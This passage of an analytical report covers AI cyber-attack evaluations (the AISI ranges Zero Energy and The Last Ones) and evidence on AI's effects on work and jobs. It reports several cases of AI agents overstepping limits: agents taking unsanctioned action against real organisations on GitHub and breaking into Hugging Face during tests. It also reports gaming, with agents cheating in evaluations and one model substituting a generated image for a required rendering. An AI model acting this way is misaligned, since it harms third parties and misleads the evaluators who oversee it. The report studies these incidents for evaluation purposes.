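GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so either each level has too few challenges for a reliable comparison or different challenges are hard for models than for people. Finding a flaw in one product is only part of attacking a company, which may run hundreds of products behind several layers of protection.

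Cyber ranges test more of an attack, because an agent has to combine many steps to reach a goal in a simulated network of computers. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

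AISI pointed out that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise agents for setting off alerts. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, an industrial range that no earlier model had finished, so AISI needed a harder test.

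### The December 2026 result

AISI spent five months building that test, a range called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The agent must obtain an administrator's credential for the research network. AISI did not build in a route to that credential, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

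On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its slowest took nearly 59 hours. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* notes that these costs cover the model's tokens but not the machines that hosted the network. A real attacker wouldn't have to pay for those machines either, since they would belong to the victim.

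| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Route to the goal | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Protection | Weak | Hardened, with automated protection on each machine |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Tokens per run | Up to 100 million | 73.1 million (median) |

This is a very large advance in eight months, but the two results don't give a rate of progress because the networks are so different. All-or-nothing scoring can also make a moderate improvement look sudden. A model that gets each of 30 essential steps right 85% of the time will finish 0.8% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 74%. The results also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, since AISI compared finished models.

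The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but that doesn't prove it always will, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. More surprisingly, AISI watched the models succeed by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, behavior it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

### What the result means for a defended company

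AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The range had no security team or AI system responding to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they could reach internal systems without first breaking into an externally exposed machine. The test therefore measured what an intruder can do from inside a network, not whether the models could get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

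An attack on a real company succeeds only if the attacker gets in, avoids the defenders and reaches the goal. Zero Energy tested only the last of these stages, but improvement there can still increase the number of successful attacks. Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 companies, gets into 10% of them and avoids the security team in 30% of those. If agents have raised the chance of then reaching the goal from 10% to 90%, the attacker will succeed against 27 companies instead of 3.

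The absence of defenders on a range matters most for agents that succeed through persistence, because an agent that tries everything can do very well there but badly against an alert company. If each conspicuous action has a 2% chance of making a security team cut off the attacker, an attack that needs 20 such actions will escape 67% of the time, but one that needs 100 will escape only 13%.

A company also has to be alert when an attack happens. If an attack starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and takes the median 15.4 hours, it will be over by 9:30 on Saturday morning. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react quickly enough.

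Haigh said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its findings a floor because larger budgets, a better harness or a human partner could improve the results.

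Haigh's judgment seems fair. The test is good evidence of danger to companies without close security monitoring, but weak evidence about companies with a strong security team on duty day and night.

The safeguards will also matter less over time. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, and Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models during 2027. They could take longer, since AISI made its comparison before the latest gains. But once such a model is available, users can run it without the original developer's monitoring.

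### Tests that reached real systems

Some evaluations in 2026 affected systems outside the test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI had its own incident during 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. It disclosed that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the prompts had described a contest, but the agents at one point seemed to recognize that they were dealing with the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The security expert Bruce Schneier said the AI had gone beyond the assignment without breaking an explicit prohibition.

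A score from such a test can overstate or understate an agent's abilities. An agent may succeed by exploiting a mistake in the test software, which takes some skill but not the skill the testers meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs but cheats in 5 of those 12, its score is 60%, but only 7 runs (35%) show that it can do the intended task. An agent can also score zero on the task while doing something far more dangerous outside it. Testers therefore need to read what the agents did as well as count their successes, and they need strong containment even for models they expect to fail. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

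### Attacks outside the tests

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining agent software built for legitimate security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

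This can be consistent with the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy, because most attackers probably don't need such research. If one company in 50 has left a password exposed, an agent that can cheaply check 10,000 companies will find 200 victims without discovering anything new. Most attackers also lack unrestricted access to the strongest models.

The evidence is also biased, because the NCSC can describe only attacks that someone notices. The agents it saw were noisy and easy to detect, but a quieter agent would be less likely to appear in its reports.

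Nobody has a good count of these attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running this kind of agent software on 8,105 machines. Some of those could belong to legitimate testers, and the number of machines doesn't show the number of attacks, since one machine could attack thousands of targets or none. The NCSC's annual figures are a better baseline. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The NCSC's reporting year ended just before the rise in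 AI-assisted attacks, so next year's figures should show whether serious incidents have increased as well as attempts.

### Whether defenders gain as much

The same skills help defenders, who also have some advantages. They can give a model their source code and full access to their network, while an attacker usually works from outside. One fix to a program can protect all its users. Testing is also becoming cheap. At $168 a run, having an agent attack a copy of a company's network every month would cost about $2,000 a year, plus the cost of the copy and of staff to fix what the agent found.

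In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test copy of AISI's own research platform for configuration errors. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is direct evidence that current models help defenders, but it comes from an organization with unusual expertise in AI and security, and the number of flaws fixed doesn't show how many remain.

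How much defenders benefit depends on how thoroughly they search for flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and attackers are able to find 50 of them. If defenders find and fix a random 50 first, attackers will have about 25 left to use. If they fix a random 90, attackers will have about 5, which may still be enough for an attack. When both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the faster side will benefit more.

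Defenders are often slower because, once a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write a repair and every customer has to test and install it without disrupting its business. Suppose a company installs a security update 30 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days from the release to develop an attack on the flaw it fixes, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts their work to one day, the company is exposed for 29. The NCSC now advises organizations to repair internet-facing systems within hours, but some old systems can't take updates at all. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes these long-standing weaknesses partly to "tech on the cheap".

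AI could also help write and test fixes, and automated defenders could eventually respond as fast as automated attackers. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, thinks such systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on, so AI will probably help attackers more in the short term. That seems right for organizations with old, neglected systems. A software company that tests its code with AI before release and can update all its customers overnight may already gain more from AI than its attackers do.

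## Assessing what the gains mean for work

A better model changes employment only through a series of steps. It must be able to do work that employers pay for, people must get more done with it, and firms must adopt it. Those firms must then change how many people they hire, what they pay or how much they produce. Researchers measure each step differently, and one step may not lead to the next.

| Question | Usual measure | Why the next step may not follow |
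|---|---|---|
| Can a model do the task? | Experts compare its work with a professional's | Someone has to explain the task and check the result |
| Does it make people faster? | Randomized trials | Firms may not buy it, or may use it little |
| Do firms use it? | Usage records | Firms may produce more, hire less or do neither |
| Do jobs, pay or output change? | Payroll data and national statistics | – |

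### Whether models can do the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The benchmark covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer. Other experts compare a model's document with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

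Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). These scores involve a lot of judgment, since two experts agree on a comparison only 71% of the time.

GDPval's tasks are also more clearly specified than most office work. The prompt contains all the necessary information, whereas a real employee often has to find out what a manager wants. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The benchmark also leaves out work that requires talking to other people or using a company's own software.

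*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests AI agents on 240 real projects, collected mostly from people who work on the freelance platform Upwork. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

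The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Better harnesses account for some of the rise. Early agents had an hour per project, while the new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the other two models. The ranking on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page does not include GPT-6 or Fable 5.2, so the best current models can probably do better.

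The two benchmarks give different scores partly because GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index is heavy on design, video and audio. Models are weaker at these, and developers can't easily check them during training. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a real rendering. A judge that didn't open the 3D file would miss this, and training with such a judge would reward models for doing it.

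Longer projects on the Remote Labor Index weren't harder for models. Models took minutes to do some coding and digital art that takes people hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. An employer therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to determine which freelance projects a model can take over.

### From finished tasks to time saved

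Suppose a worker gives a task to a model, checks the result and redoes the task by hand if the result is bad. If T is the time the task takes by hand, r the time spent on instructions and checking, and p the model's chance of success, the expected time is

$$E = r + (1-p)\,T$$

For a seven-hour task with a 74% chance of success and an hour of checking, the formula gives an expected time of 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. For a 28.9-hour project with a 15.8% chance of success and three hours of checking, it gives 27.3 hours, a saving of only 5%. The worker loses time whenever the chance of success (p) is smaller than the checking time divided by the task time (r/T). The formula also assumes that the worker always spots bad work, which is optimistic.

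In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). Most tasks took an hour or two, so even 20 minutes spent instructing the AI and checking its work could use up much of the possible time saving.

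That result is now out of date, because coding agents have improved a lot. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

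METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't help with the rest, the true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

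Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Value may have risen less than speed because people who can build a dashboard in ten minutes build some that nobody needs.

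Epoch AI instead examined finished work. It had AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. This method includes the kinds of tasks that developers withheld from METR's trial, but it depends on models' guesses about human time, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical. Even at OpenAI, agents working without human help failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October.

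### A job with seven automated tasks

Speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up a whole job by the same amount. Suppose a 40-hour week consists of ten four-hour tasks, and AI fully automates seven of them. The other three still take 12 hours, so the worker can produce at most 40/12, or about 3.3, times as much. If each automated task needs an hour of checking, the week's work takes 19 hours, and the worker can produce at most 2.1 times as much.

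Now suppose one of the remaining tasks is a weekly meeting at which a client approves one project. Output can't rise until the client agrees to approve more, so the worker only gains 21 spare hours.

The automated tasks may also take up little of a worker's week. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of developing software. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI doubles the speed of coding, total output rises by 18%. If AI makes coding instantaneous, output rises by only 43%.

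Even when the gain per worker is large, its effect on the number of jobs depends on demand. If a firm's ten workers each produce 2.1 times as much as before, it needs only five of them to meet the same demand. But if lower prices double the demand, it needs all ten.

### Whether firms use the models

Usage data show whether firms find the new models worth using. OpenAI's December 2026 report, *The demand for frontier intelligence*, covers the company's business users from 20 April to 22 November. Weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for large reasoning models and 1.4-fold for all models, so the large reasoning models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. Staff in technical departments such as engineering used them more than staff in sales or administration.

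This is good evidence of demand for stronger models among existing customers. But the number of requests is a poor measure of useful work, because someone who asks three times before getting a usable answer makes more requests than someone who gets one the first time. Changes in prices or default settings can also move people to a different model.

OpenAI also examined whether benchmark gains predict adoption. It sorted GDPval's tasks into 19 departments and measured how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in each. Departments with larger improvements tended to shift more of their requests to frontier models, but the correlation was only 0.34, which means that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With 19 departments, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the relationship could be due to chance.

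OpenAI's suggestion that benchmarks may help forecast usage is reasonable, but this result only weakly supports it. A legal department may be slow to adopt a better model because of confidentiality rules, while a marketing department may adopt a barely improved one because its competitors have.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms, together employing 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

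After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the firms grew by 6%.

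The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people; the number leaving or losing their jobs didn't increase. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. We would expect this pattern if AI were doing the simpler work that firms used to give to beginners.

The evidence is weaker after accounting for education. Without controls, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt graduate jobs in general. But the adjustment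 could also hide a real effect, because AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes another objection, that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for interest rates alone made almost no difference, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

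### Why other studies find no clear effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with that of older graduates, young people without degrees, and recent graduates in earlier summers. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

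This can be consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is employed, just not in an exposed occupation. In the ADP data, 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed groups of occupations at the start. Their employment in those groups fell by 11%, which removed about 6% of all young people's jobs, but growth in other occupations replaced most of these, and the total fell by only 2%.

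*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, supports this explanation. It groups people by college major, so it can follow graduates who end up in unrelated jobs. Among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Surveys can also miss moderate effects because they cover far fewer people than payroll records. If a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 7% are unemployed, the unemployment rate would have to change by more than 2 percentage points between two summers to be distinguishable from chance. The ADP payroll sample is also biased because it contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys.

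Studies of the whole workforce are even less likely to detect a problem limited to beginners. In 2025, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* presented a Budget Lab at Yale analysis, which found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they made up a tenth of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them would lower its total employment by about 2%.

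Some exposed occupations have grown. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares employment in 2017–19 with employment in 2023–26. Men's employment grew faster in more exposed occupations, while women's employment growth hardly varied with exposure. The comparison spans the pandemic, so it is weak evidence of what AI caused, but it shows that highly exposed occupations don't necessarily shrink.

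Freelance work may react sooner, because clients can stop commissioning it without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork. Demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories. Experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while price became more useful. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets for projects related to AI, so some of the lost demand may have moved to other kinds of work.

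Together, these studies suggest that widespread job losses by mid-2026 are unlikely and that a weaker market for beginners in exposed occupations is fairly likely. It is uncertain how much of that weakness comes from AI, and even more uncertain how much comes from reasoning training, because the payroll comparison starts almost two years before o1, when ChatGPT ran on models without such training.

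Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports that US employers cited AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total. These explanations don't establish that AI caused the cuts, because a company that wants to cut costs anyway may prefer to cite AI rather than weak sales.

### Pay and the national figures

Studies of pay disagree too. Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) reports an analysis by Apollo Global Management in which real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, though only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. Business Today describes research by the job site Indeed that found advertised pay was 5.7% higher in exposed jobs. That premium fell to 2.4% after researchers compared the same job titles over time and adjusted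 for seniority. The seniority adjustment matters because average advertised pay rises when firms advertise fewer junior jobs, even if nobody gets a raise. The two results are also not directly comparable, because Indeed measured pay offered to new workers and Apollo measured what people earn.

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so productivity growth did not visibly jump as reasoning models improved. AI could still have contributed. If it saved 20% of the time on 5% of all hours worked, the same output would take 1% fewer hours. That would be a large share of a year's growth, but new equipment, changes in the mix of industries and the business cycle can easily have effects as large.

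In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. A narrower measure, labor's share of nonfarm business output, was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947, according to Black Enterprise.

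Labor's share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour. If output per hour rises by 2.1% and real hourly pay by 1%, a share of 50.1% falls to 49.6% in a year, even if no one loses a job. Such a fall might mean that employers are keeping the gains from AI, but weak bargaining power would have the same effect. High profits at chip makers would also lower the share, even if none of their customers had replaced a worker. The share was already declining in the early 2000s, long before reasoning models existed.

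Neither national figure separates firms that use reasoning models from firms that use older chatbots or no AI. Comparing adopters with other firms would help, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the two groups may differ in other ways. A company may buy AI and hire more people because it is growing fast, which would make AI appear to create jobs. A large employer could avoid this problem by giving the models to randomly chosen offices first and comparing their hiring, pay and output with those of its other offices a year later.
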